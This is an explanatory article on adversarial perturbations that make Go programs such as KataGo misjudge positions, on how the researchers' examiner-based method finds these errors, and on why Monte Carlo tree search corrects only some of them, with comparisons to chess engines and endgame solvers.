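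One of their examples comes from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game. White has just played E3, and Black should answer at E1, which kills a group of white stones. With 50 simulations, KataGo chooses E1. The researchers then add a stone at B19, on the top edge of the board, and another at P1, ten columns to the right of E1. Neither stone changes who is winning or what Black should do. With the same 50 simulations, KataGo plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1.

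### From pixels to stones

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. A researcher uses the network's gradient (how its output responds to a small change in each input) to change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. The network then gives the picture a different label. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

None of this carries over directly to Go. A point on the board is empty, black or white, so the smallest possible change is a whole stone, which everyone can see. A single extra stone can also reverse a capturing race. Anyone can confirm that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but no human can reliably say who is ahead in a complicated Go position.

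The network's input grids also depend on each other. AlphaGo Zero's eight grids for one player's stones are nearly identical because each turn adds at most one stone, and KataGo's liberty grids are determined by the stones. Flipping a single number in one grid would usually create an input that no game could produce.

Lan and colleagues therefore add moves to the end of the game record and let the program compute its input as usual. A game with the moves $a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ becomes

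$$a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, b_0, b_1$$

In the two-stone version, each player adds one stone, so it is still the same player's turn. In the one-stone version, either $b_0$ or $b_1$ is a pass.

The added stones must be meaningless, which the paper defines as being worth no more than a pass. Let $V(s)$ be a trusted estimate of the winning chances of the player to move in position *s*. In this paper, values run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to +1. Let $F(s,a)$ be the same position with the stone *a* added and the same player still to move. The stone is meaningless if

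$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta_{\mathrm{eq}}, \qquad \eta_{\mathrm{eq}} = 0.1$$

so it may change the winning chances by at most ten percentage points. In the two-stone version, each stone has to pass this test separately. Otherwise a valuable black stone and a valuable white stone could cancel each other out.

The stones must also lie in settled territory. KataGo's ownership predictions run from −1 for one player to +1 for the other, and the researchers use only points where the prediction's absolute value is above 0.8. A move there normally wastes a turn, which people can recognise quickly.

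### A stronger program as judge

The trusted estimate comes from a program that the paper calls the examiner. This is KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations per position. The program under test is the target. An original position *s* and a perturbed position *s′* count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\mathrm{eq}}$$

The added stones might mislead the examiner as well, because it relies on a network too. To reduce this risk, the researchers give the examiner a hint, which is its own best move from the original position, $a^*_s$. They play that move in the perturbed position, have the examiner evaluate the result, and keep the higher of the two estimates:

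$$V(s') \leftarrow \max\bigl(V(s'),\; 1 - V(T(s', a^*_s))\bigr)$$

Here $T(s', a^*_s)$ is the position after the move. Its value is subtracted from 1 because it is now the opponent's turn. In the KataGo example, the hint would put a black stone on E1, so the examiner wouldn't have to find that move again. With the hint, the method can detect a mistake even when the target and the examiner are the same program.

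### Wrong values and wrong moves

The researchers test for two kinds of mistake. One is a wrong value. If *v* is the target's estimate, the perturbation succeeds when

$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The target must be roughly right about the original position and badly wrong about the perturbed one. The threshold $\eta_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is 0.5 in some runs and 0.7 in others.

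The other is a wrong move. A position may have several good moves, so a changed move isn't enough, and the test measures how much worse the new move is. These invented numbers for the KataGo example show what the test requires at a threshold of 0.7.

| | Original position | With two added stones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target's move | E1 | E11 |
| Examiner's value of the position | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Examiner's value of E1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
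| Examiner's value of E11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The target's move before the change loses nothing, but its move afterwards loses 0.73, which is over the threshold. The test also requires E1 to remain a good move in the perturbed position and E11 to be a bad one in the original. These two conditions rule out cases where the added stones changed what Black should play. They also make the mistake easier for a person to check, because E1 is good and E11 is bad on both boards.

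### Searching about 600,000 positions per game

A game counts as a success if the researchers find one suitable perturbed position anywhere in it. They try one stone first and two only if that fails, so the two-stone success rates include the games where one stone was enough. On average, a game has about 600,000 perturbed positions to try.

Running the examiner on all of them would take far too long. Even finding the meaningless stones would take 36 million simulations for a game with about 300 positions, 150 possible moves in each and 800 simulations per check. The method saves work in two ways.

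The method goes through the game backwards. If a stone would gain something at move 250, it would almost certainly have done so at move 249, when the board was at least as open. Once the examiner has found that a stone matters, the method can normally rule it out as meaningless in all earlier positions.

It also uses a cheap test to discard most candidates. If a perturbed position is equivalent to the original and the target is wrong about its value by at least $\eta_{\mathrm{adv}}$, it follows that

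$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\mathrm{adv}} - \eta_{\mathrm{eq}}$$

The examiner has already computed $V(s)$, so checking this takes only one run of the target. Suppose the examiner gives Black a 90% chance in the original position and the threshold is 0.7. If the target gives Black 50% in the perturbed position, the difference is 0.4, less than the required 0.6, and the method can discard the position without running the examiner again. More than 99% of candidates fail this test.

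Finding wrong moves by KataGo's network at the higher threshold took an average of 231,895 target evaluations per game but only 707 examiner searches. The method was about 232 times faster than running the examiner on every candidate.

The search works backwards from the end of each game and stops at its first success, so it returns the latest example it can find. The examples are therefore probably weighted towards late positions with a lot of settled territory.

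### Results for networks without search

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a research program from Taiwan. They used 99 games: AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, its games against AlphaGo Master (another DeepMind program), Master's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup. The table gives the share of games in which adding up to two stones caused the network alone to make a mistake.

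| Program | Wrong value, 0.5 | Wrong value, 0.7 | Wrong move, 0.5 | Wrong move, 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

The paper's summary figure of over 90% holds at the threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a single stone made KataGo's network choose a losing move in 70% of games. At the extreme threshold of 0.9, where the network had to go from almost right to almost completely wrong, up to two stones still changed KataGo's value in 62% of games and its move in 48%.

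These percentages reflect how many perturbed positions a game offers. The networks handle nearly all of them well, but at least one nearly always fails. For KataGo, finding a wrong value at the lower threshold took about 6,000 evaluations per game on average, and finding a wrong move took about 128,000. CGI's value output was much more fragile, and finding an error in it took only about 40 evaluations.

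Stronger programs were harder to push into wrong moves, and KataGo did much better than the others, but the pattern did not hold for value estimates. KataGo's value estimates were easier to distort than Leela Zero's, even though KataGo wins more than 99% of their games when both use 800 simulations.

Restricting the added stones to settled territory made the attack harder. Without this restriction, two stones could make KataGo's network choose a losing move at the 0.7 threshold in every game from the four collections tested. When the stones had to be in settled territory, the success rate ranged from 80% to 100% across the collections.

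Success rates were lowest for AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, averaging about 80% across the four programs for both kinds of mistake at the higher threshold. Master had won all 60 of these games, so the researchers suspected that one-sided games are easier to judge. A player far ahead can also make a poor move and still be winning, in which case the move doesn't count as a mistake in this test.

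To check, they generated games between a 40-block KataGo with 800 simulations per move and a weaker 20-block version. When the weaker side had only five simulations per move, the one-stone attack produced no wrong moves in any of the 20 games. Success rates rose as the weaker side got more simulations. The players' strength matters less than the gap between them. In amateur games from the Fox server, the success rates were 94% for values and 87% for moves.

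### With up to 50 simulations

Next the researchers let KataGo search. This made the tests much slower, so they used only the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and a threshold of 0.5. In the table, one simulation means the network alone.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, up to two | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
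| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

A very small search didn't help KataGo choose better moves. With five simulations, one meaningless stone was enough to mislead it in every game, compared with 84% of games for the network alone. KataGo clearly improved between 25 and 50 simulations, especially against a single stone.

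In the paper's detailed results, KataGo with 50 simulations plays a wrong move in 13 of the 19 games, or 68%. The abstract gives the rate of losing moves as 58%, but in the detailed results that is the rate for wrong values. With so few games, the true rate of wrong moves could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

It's also debatable whether KataGo is superhuman with 50 simulations. Lan and colleagues argue that the best programs are already superhuman at that number, citing MuZero, a later DeepMind program. Wang and colleagues put the threshold for KataGo at about 128. One published example uses a search of 100 simulations, but there are no success rates for searches of more than 50.

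### What three amateurs could recognise

The mistakes are only interesting if a weaker player can recognise them, so the researchers showed three amateurs 100 examples drawn at random from all the experiments. The amateurs were ranked 2-kyu (a decent club player), 3-dan and 5-dan.

The amateurs could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the perturbations, and they accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. In one of the harder cases, a white stone at J3 threatened to capture a black stone at J2. The added stone gained White something, but not enough to affect the result, and the players had to count both sides' territory to be sure.

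The researchers then checked whether the wrong moves turned a win into a loss. They could confirm this in every case when the target was a network without search, but in only 70% of cases when the target used search. They explain that search avoids the most obvious blunders, so the remaining mistakes are subtler.

The abstract again differs from the details. It says that 90% of the examples lead to an obviously inferior move, but in the details 90% is the share of examples in which the amateurs quickly recognised the stones as meaningless.

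These players also saw the original board and the program's original move, so they only had to recognise that E1 was better than E11, which is much easier than finding E1 themselves. The claim that the mistakes are obvious even to beginners therefore goes beyond what the test measured, since no beginner took part and everyone received this hint.

A separate experiment used a weaker program instead of people to check the network's moves. The game was 9×9 NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The checker was an older kind of search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target network. Even so, in 10 of 20 self-play games, the researchers found a perturbed position where the network made a serious mistake that the checker could identify.

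### Does the move history cause the mistake?

Wang and colleagues object that the perturbed positions come with an unrealistic move history. In the KataGo example, the record shows White playing E3, then Black and White each placing a pointless stone. This implies that KataGo, as Black, could have played E1 one turn earlier but chose to waste the move.

Networks learn to treat recent moves as evidence of which move is best. In an explanation quoted in the chess forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, David Wu imagines a row of tiles with a lever at each end, where only a deep search can reveal which lever is the right one. If a strong program has just walked left, its search probably reached the levers, so it makes sense to keep walking left. A policy network that receives recent moves as input will learn this habit, which Wu considers useful in a search.

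By the same reasoning, if two strong players have both just ignored E1, a move there probably isn't urgent. The network's mistake could come more from relying on a false move history than from misevaluating the stones.

Lan and colleagues found some support for this, reporting that many wrong moves arise because the programs rely too heavily on which move was played last. If KataGo's input shows White's E3 as the last move, with both added stones still on the board, the network finds E1 without any search.

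They used this to build a partial remedy. It runs the network on the same stones with the last few moves in a different order, $\bar{s}$, and averages the two sets of priors:

$$p_r(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s) + p(a \mid \bar{s})}{2}$$

On the 19 self-play games, this reduced the attack's success rate in making KataGo's network choose a wrong move from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. A search of 25 simulations had reduced the one-stone rate to 79% and left the two-stone rate at 100%.

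So the history accounts for some of the mistakes, but this experiment can't show how many, because half of each averaged prior still comes from the original order and the added stones remain in the history. A cleaner test would remove the history. KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation explains how to enter a position as stones with no moves, though it recommends supplying the real moves when they are available. The researchers don't report trying this, and their explanation about the last move covers wrong moves but not wrong values.

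Wang and colleagues also point out that no opponent could force these positions. An attacker who could make KataGo play a particular pointless move could also make it resign. This is a good reason not to treat the results as a way to beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a game towards the positions they found.

But the researchers wanted to test whether the programs' knowledge applies to any legal position, as a human's does. They propose the perturbed positions as a benchmark and as extra training data. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether an opponent could bring the positions about. The failures could also matter to someone who uses KataGo to review amateur games, since beginners often play pointless moves and ignore urgent ones.

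This reply answers the point about force better than the point about history. A network can go wrong because its evaluations depend on opponents playing sensibly, or because it fails to detect that the white group can die. These are different faults, but the success rates combine them.

### Mistakes that the examiner shares

The method can only find mistakes that its examiner doesn't make. Suppose a game contains a large ring group that is about to die. KataGo lost most of its games to the ring attack even with 4,096 simulations, so an examiner with 800 would probably rate the group as safe. If the target also rates it as safe, the method records the target's estimate as correct.

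The method also misses some mistakes when the added stones mislead both programs. The examiner's value for the perturbed position then changes too, and the method discards the position because it no longer seems equivalent to the original. The hint recovers some of these cases, but it keeps the higher of two estimates, so it can only correct an examiner that has become too pessimistic about the player to move.

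The researchers also removed the original positions where the examiner's network and its search differed by more than 0.1. This made the examples easier to verify but left out positions where the network was already unreliable.

The choice of examiner also affects how to interpret the decline with more simulations. The examiner and the target in that test were both versions of KataGo, so as the target's search grows towards 800 simulations, the two programs become more alike and should disagree less, whether or not they are right. The decline shows that search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it gives no information about mistakes that survive a search of 800 simulations.

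The conference version of the paper also distinguishes these failures from ladders and "long dragons" (large, winding groups), which confuse programs in normal positions as well. A perturbed position counts as a failure only if the program gets the original position right. A player can recognise a ladder and expect trouble, but nobody can tell from looking at a perturbed position whether KataGo will fail there. Perturbed positions fit the usual meaning of a blind spot less well, since most of them cause no mistake.

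### Checks that don't need a stronger program

Some later studies avoid the problem of the examiner by using changes that don't affect the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network and a tree search in the same way. A chess position with no pawns and no castling has the same value if the board is rotated or reflected. If the program gives two such boards very different values, at least one must be wrong, so the test can find an error without anyone knowing which value it is.

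Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions of this kind and ran the program with 400 evaluations per position. On a scale from −1 to +1, its value changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large errors were rare, as they were among the perturbed Go positions. When they searched for bad cases with an algorithm instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

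A program may also treat two equivalent positions differently just because its search was too short. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), repeated an earlier study of this type on Stockfish, the leading chess program. They reproduced its inconsistencies at the original depth of ten half-moves, but found far fewer with deeper searches and positions from real games. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth. They traced most of the inconsistencies to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Stockfish searches very differently from KataGo, so these results don't transfer directly, but the searches in the Go tests with 50 simulations or fewer may also have been too short.

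In Go, exact solvers could replace the examiner in some positions. Husna and Müller (2025) compare KataGo's moves in endgame puzzles with a solver's perfect solutions. Other solvers prove whether a group can live or die and work out a relevance zone. The losing side's moves outside this zone can't affect the winner's strategy. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) examines 83 problems that such programs solved on the full-sized board. If a researcher added a stone for the losing side outside the zone, the proof would show that it made no difference to that fight, whereas Lan's team had only an estimate with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The proof would cover only that local fight, not the result of the whole game.

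In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models, asking six of them to evaluate chess positions before and after a half-turn of the board. The most consistent model's two values were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the added-stone experiment on KataGo's newer convolutional networks or on the transformers it has used since August 2026, so the success rates from 2022 may not describe the current program.

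## Why does search correct only some of these errors?

With 50 simulations, many of the added stones that had misled KataGo's network no longer misled the program, but added stones could still make it misjudge the position in 58% of games. KataGo has much more trouble with ring-shaped groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes five ring positions in which KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

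A search can correct the network's error only if enough simulations reach positions that the network evaluates correctly to change the average. Whether this happens depends on how far away those positions are and how the search combines its evaluations. If the network repeats its mistake at every step, the search may find nothing to correct it until the end of the line of play.

### Reaching the end of a long line

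Suppose a search divides its simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors. If every move in a line has a prior of *p*, a share of $p^d$ gets *d* moves deep, so reaching that depth once takes about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{d}$$

simulations. For a 60-move ladder, that is 22 simulations at a prior of 0.95, 560 at 0.9 and 650,000 at 0.8. The shares multiply, so a slightly lower prior at each move makes an enormous difference by the end.

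The figure of 22 is obviously too low. Each simulation adds only one position to the tree, so a line of 60 moves needs at least 60. A position also uses up one simulation when the search adds it, and passes on only the later ones. Counting those gives

$$N \approx 1 + \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p^d}$$

| Prior of each move | Simple estimate | Counting one simulation per position |
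| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 22 | 415 |
| 0.90 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 0.80 | 650,000 | 3.3 million |

PUCT divides simulations this way only while all the moves look equally good. Once their averages differ, it favours the better ones, and a move can get far more than its prior share. In xela's working ladder, Leela Zero's network 91 correctly favoured G4 as the first move, but then gave White's correct next move, F6, a prior of only 13%, compared with 32% and 26% for two wrong moves. A few simulations showed that neither wrong move was good for White, and the search then gave F6 255 simulations.

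A move that looks worse than the favourite gets less than its share. PUCT keeps the scores of the competing moves roughly level, and the favourite's own bonus is tiny once it has most of the simulations. The other move's bonus therefore has to make up the whole difference in average value, *Δ*. Solving for its number of simulations gives approximately

$$N(b) \approx \frac{c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(b)\,\sqrt{N}}{\Delta}$$

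where *N* is the total at that position. A hundred times as much search gives the neglected move only about ten times as many simulations. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, a prior of 0.05% and a disadvantage of 0.2, a move would get about three simulations out of 1.3 million. That is how often Leela Zero's network 266 tried Black's escape in Dave Sigaty's test.

xela also let the small network 45 run for about a million simulations on the working ladder. It put 967,909 into the wrong move, C3, and 13,831 into the ladder. The estimated winning chances were 37.5% and 35.4%, a difference of 0.042 on the scale from −1 to +1. The formula predicts about 7,000 simulations for the ladder, which is the right order of magnitude, although Leela Zero's settings differ from KataGo's. So a difference of two percentage points was enough to leave the correct move with little over 1% of the search.

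### How much reading a ladder takes

The same experiments show that search can also correct a bad prior with little computation. In the table, White has just started the working ladder with G4, so running to F5 is a mistake. Each network had 2,000 simulations.

| Network | Prior of F5 | Simulations on F5 | Move chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 60% | 1,977 | F5 (mistake) |
| 57 | 31% | 66 | Q16 |
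| 91 | 59% | 189 | R15 |
| 116 | 19% | 64 | R15 |
| 157 | 1% | 14 | O3 |
| 173 | 5% | 29 | O3 |
| 258 | not listed | 0 | R15 |

Network 91 gave the mistake a prior of 59%, nearly as high as network 45's, but spent less than a tenth of its simulations on it. Networks 57, 91 and 116 searched the ladder to the end. Networks 157 and 173 searched only a few steps, because their value output showed sooner that Black was losing.

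Reading fewer steps saves simulations but is risky when the value output is wrong. In the failing ladder, search with network 57 took a little over 500 simulations to find that White should play C3 instead of starting the chase. Search with the stronger network 116 stopped partway and relied on that network's mistaken value estimate.

A network that needs only 20 simulations to judge a ladder can also fail if the ladder comes up later in a variation. Suppose the ladder starts after five moves, and each move gets half the simulations of the position before it. The search then needs at least 640 simulations at the start for 20 to reach the ladder. xela describes such a ladder as "over the horizon".

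KataGo's ladder reader makes most of this search unnecessary. Sigaty tried KataGo's 15-block network on the position that Leela Zero had failed to solve with 1.3 million simulations. KataGo solved it in 252 simulations, only three of which went to Leela Zero's mistaken move.

### Exploring widely or reading deeply

Raising c_PUCT would make the search try unlikely moves sooner, but it would also make long ladders harder to read. Uberdude points out this conflict in *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*. Programs sometimes miss a move only one step away because they explore too little, whereas reading a ladder requires going quickly down a single line.

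A move with no simulations has to wait until its bonus makes up for its lower starting value. If that difference is *g*, the wait is about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{g}{c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P}\right)^2$$

With a difference of 0.2 and KataGo's c_PUCT, the search first tries a move with a prior of 1% after about 330 simulations. With a prior of 0.1% it takes 33,000, and with 0.01% it takes 3.3 million. Doubling c_PUCT would cut each of these to a quarter. But if the extra exploration also lowered each ladder move's share of simulations from 95% to 80%, the search would need about 8,000 times as many simulations to reach the end of a 60-move ladder.

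Another poster, moha, objected that reading a ladder quickly requires high priors on both players' moves. If a ladder works, the network should give running a low prior, and if it fails, it should give chasing a low prior. A network that gives both moves high priors hasn't learned to tell working ladders from failing ones. The criticism is fair, but Leela Zero's networks often favoured continuing a ladder once the stone had run, so their searches could follow a chase quickly after trying its first move.

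### One refutation among a thousand simulations

Suppose 1,000 simulations have passed through one of Black's moves. Of these, 950 reached positions where the network gives Black a 0.7 chance of winning, and 50 reached a refutation where it gives Black only 0.1. The average is

$$\frac{950 \times 0.7 + 50 \times 0.1}{1000} = 0.67$$

A minimax search would already value the move at 0.1.

The average starts to fall properly once PUCT prefers the refutation on White's turn in the tree. From White's side it is worth 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the other replies, so nearly all the later simulations should go there. If all of them do, Black's average changes like this:

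| Further simulations into the refutation | Black's average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 425 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.40 |
| 4,700 | 0.20 |

If Black's best alternative is worth 0.5, it has the better average after about 425 more simulations. By then the rejected move has 1,425 simulations, so a program that plays the most-searched move also has to give the alternative more than 1,425 simulations before it changes its choice.

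Search takes longer to correct an error when the refutation is several moves deep. The search first has to change its choice at White's last decision, which lowers the average at Black's decision before it, and so on back to the start. In xela's test of network 45 on the working ladder, simulation 236 reached a position well past the middle of the board, where the network gave White a 47% chance, better than the 43% it gave White for C3. But the search put no more of its 2,000 simulations into that line, and one good evaluation couldn't raise the average of G4 by much.

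It is sometimes reasonable for a search to stay with its first choice. In the thread where Uberdude described the conflict over exploration, iopq complained that Leela Zero did this after thousands of simulations, even when another move's winning chances were 0.3 percentage points higher. If the first choice had a prior of 0.6 and the other move a prior of 0.1, a search with KataGo's constant would take about 34,000 simulations to make the other move the most searched. Such a small difference is unlikely to decide a game, so the delay does little harm, but it matters when the only winning move has a low prior.

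### When every position contains the same mistake

Averaging helps because many of the network's errors cancel out. If its estimates in 100 positions had independent errors of about 0.2, the error in their average would be about 0.02. But if all 100 positions contain the same ring and the network overrates the ring's owner by 0.2 every time, the average is also 0.2 too high, and more simulations with the same error don't reduce it.

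How many moves an error lasts can therefore matter more than its size. In one problem from *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, the solver's network misjudged the first two moves of the solution, but its values matched the correct result from the third move on. A search only had to look three moves ahead to reach accurate values.

The mistake with rings often lasts until the capture is close. Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to avoid it. KataGo's win rate against the adversary was an imperfect measure, because the adversary's search predicts KataGo less accurately when KataGo searches more. A larger search might also make KataGo form fewer rings without judging them any better. So the researchers' Go expert examined ten games that KataGo, with 1,600 simulations per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. The expert found the last position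 in each game where KataGo could still win, and tested those positions with larger searches.

The second set in the table contains six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake.

| Simulations | Correct in the first ten | Correct in the six with a quick capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
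| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the remaining position with a quick capture, KataGo still chose wrongly after a million simulations but found the right move with 2.5 million.

The capture is only three moves away, and the search would reach it after about 1,100 simulations if each move had a prior of 0.1. With priors of 0.01, it would take about a million, which is closer to what happened in the hardest case. Low priors are plausible because a network that evaluates a ring as safe is unlikely to favor moves that attack or defend it. The same mistake can therefore distort the values and keep the search away from the moves that would expose it.

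The adversary also adapted to larger searches. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of its wins against the smaller search and 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million simulations. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first group and 8.4 in the second. If each move receives 0.2 of the simulations spent on the move before it, search needs 25 times as many simulations to reach a capture two moves further away.

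The five positions that remained unsolved after a billion simulations came from games in which KataGo used a million, and nobody chose them for being especially difficult. Five positions are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they make it unlikely that a hundred or even a thousand times as much search would fix most of the games KataGo loses this way.

### A chase, a race and a single missing move

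A ladder is "virtually unbranching", as Wang and colleagues put it, so a search that finds the right line can extend it one position at a time. The main difficulty is the ladder's length. ELF OpenGo made fewer ladder mistakes with 6,400 simulations than with 1,600, but it still made some.

A capturing race is shorter but offers many more lines. Suppose each side has five outside liberties and Black moves first. Black needs five moves to capture and White makes four in between, and either side can fill the liberties in any order. That gives

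$$5! \times (5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2) = 14{,}400$$

possible sequences. A tree that treated every order separately and searched them evenly would add nearly 27,000 positions before it reached the first capture. In a nine-move ladder with no alternatives, the capture could be the ninth position it added.

Most of this work is repetition, because the 27,000 entries in the tree represent only 455 different arrangements of stones. A search that recognised the duplicates could avoid much of it. A person can settle the race without reading any of these positions, by counting liberties, five against five. A network that evaluates the race correctly would also settle it immediately. But if its evaluation is wrong from the start, the search has to find the correction separately in many branches, and players can also interrupt the race with threats elsewhere.

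In a perturbed position, the right move may be only one step away, as E1 was in Lan's example. With 50 simulations and a starting difference of 0.2, the search tries only moves with a prior above about 2.6%. If E1's prior were below that, KataGo would never search it. A larger search should try it, and if the network then evaluates the result correctly, a few more simulations may change KataGo's choice.

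An early neural program made another mistake that a few moves of search should correct. Uberdude recalls that, shortly before AlphaGo, the program had trapped some important stones in a well-known shape. Its opponent tried an escape that, according to Uberdude, everyone stronger than 20-kyu knows will fail. The program answered the first move correctly but the second one wrongly, and lost. Strong players rarely attempt this escape, so the training games had probably not taught the network how to stop it.

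### The position that KataGo loses as Black

A program can also lose an easy position if winning takes too many correct moves in a row. Wang and colleagues built such a position by hand, in which Black has several unconnected columns of stones, with a large white group on the right. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them immediately. Otherwise Black connects any two that are still apart. Once all the columns are connected, Black captures the white group.

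This rule guarantees that Black wins, but in games against itself from this position, KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because the plan is long and a single missed connection loses the game. A 5% failure rate per reply would produce about this many losses over ten replies, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6.

Each answer is one move away, so the search shouldn't need to read 60 moves to find it. But the reward comes only much later, when Black captures the white group. If the network doesn't recognise that the columns can always connect, it may value a move elsewhere almost as highly as the connection. KataGo then has to make the same difficult comparison many times. This position is very unlikely to occur in a real game, so the 40% is evidence about long plans but only weak evidence of how often KataGo loses games this way.

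### Search traps and the older Go programs

Researchers found some of these problems before programs used value networks. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a search trap as the position after a bad move that gives the opponent a short, forced win. The trap's level is the length of that win, counting both players' moves. They studied UCT, an earlier form of KataGo's search that also averages its results but has no priors from a network.

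In chess, UCT reliably found the win in a level-3 trap but had trouble at levels 5 and 7. In one level-5 example, it valued the losing move at −0.066, close to the −0.056 it gave the move it preferred, although the losing move's true value was −1. UCT still overrated the trap when Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside it and let UCT examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT spent nearly 70% of its effort at level 5, and nearly 95% at level 7, on positions deeper than the winning line.

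Such traps are common in chess. About 12% of positions taken from grandmaster games after 47 half-moves contained a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers considered them unlikely in Go, where the result normally depends on territory across the whole board and games don't end abruptly. This difference helped explain why UCT had worked so well in Go and so poorly in chess.

The ring positions are an exception. A Go game continues after a capture, but losing a group of that size can decide it as completely as checkmate. KataGo's network recognises most short tactics before any search, so a trap is dangerous mainly when the network misjudges it. The network does misjudge the ring positions with a capture three moves later, and KataGo needed hundreds of thousands of simulations to correct the error in some of them.

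*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, by Huang and Müller, examines programs from 2012 and 2013, which still evaluated positions using fast, partly random games. The paper distinguishes positions that a better search could solve from those that required improving the fast games.

One of their tests had 15 positions in which White had two groups that would live with sensible play but often died in the fast games. If each group survived 60% of the time, both survived in only

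$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

of the games, so the program thought Black was ahead in a lost position. Most of the programs whose estimates the researchers could obtain failed more than half of the cases. A program called Fuego failed all 15 at the strictest threshold, even with 128,000 fast games per decision. When the researchers made one of the two groups completely safe, search could often settle the remaining fight.

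Huang and Müller also tested 33 positions with seki standoffs. Increasing the search from 1,000 to 128,000 fast games usually helped only slightly. Programs that used specific knowledge about seki in their fast games did much better, and the best two solved every case. Huang and Müller explain that if the fast games consistently misplay the crucial moves, the correct answer doesn't "trickle up" the tree until much too late.

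KataGo has replaced those fast games with a far more accurate network, but its search has the same difficulty when the network is consistently wrong. The two-group test also shows why several fights at once are especially hard. The search has to resolve both fights before the evaluation is right, so their lengths add up, and the players can also switch between them at any point.

### KataGo against an exact solver

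Endgames offer a cleaner test because a solver can prove which moves win. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. Their solver works out each area exactly and combines the results. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a one-point mistake by White loses the game.

The test positions include 22 published puzzles and a second version of each, taken from Müller's earlier work, with the areas clearly separated. Others come from games the solver had played perfectly and from simplified versions of one large puzzle, C.11. The table gives the share of correct moves by a strong 18-block KataGo network, averaged over five runs.

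| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search helped most on the difficult puzzles, which usually had only one or two winning moves. The other two sets often had four to ten, so even an imprecise choice could win. A weak six-block network gained much less from 100 simulations, improving from 40% to 43.6% on the original puzzles.

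Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 simulations. The weak network generally kept improving but reached only about 60% on the difficult puzzles. The strong network improved at first, then made more mistakes. Chance may explain part of that decline, since one puzzle in a set of 22 changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. In *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), the thesis behind the paper, Husna also reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. But two puzzles show how a longer search can go wrong.

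In puzzle C.3, White's only winning move is K1. The network gave J13 a high prior, and the search correctly moved away from it. F11, which also loses, started with a low prior, but its share of the simulations grew, and after the first 25,600 it received almost all the rest. K1's share rose for a while and then fell. KataGo never evaluated K1 as a win, and gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning.

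The separated version of C.11 has 29 areas and four winning moves. KataGo began to choose one of the winning moves, P9, after 1,600 simulations, but with a longer search it switched to C5, which loses. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances throughout, so more search changed its choice without helping it distinguish between them.

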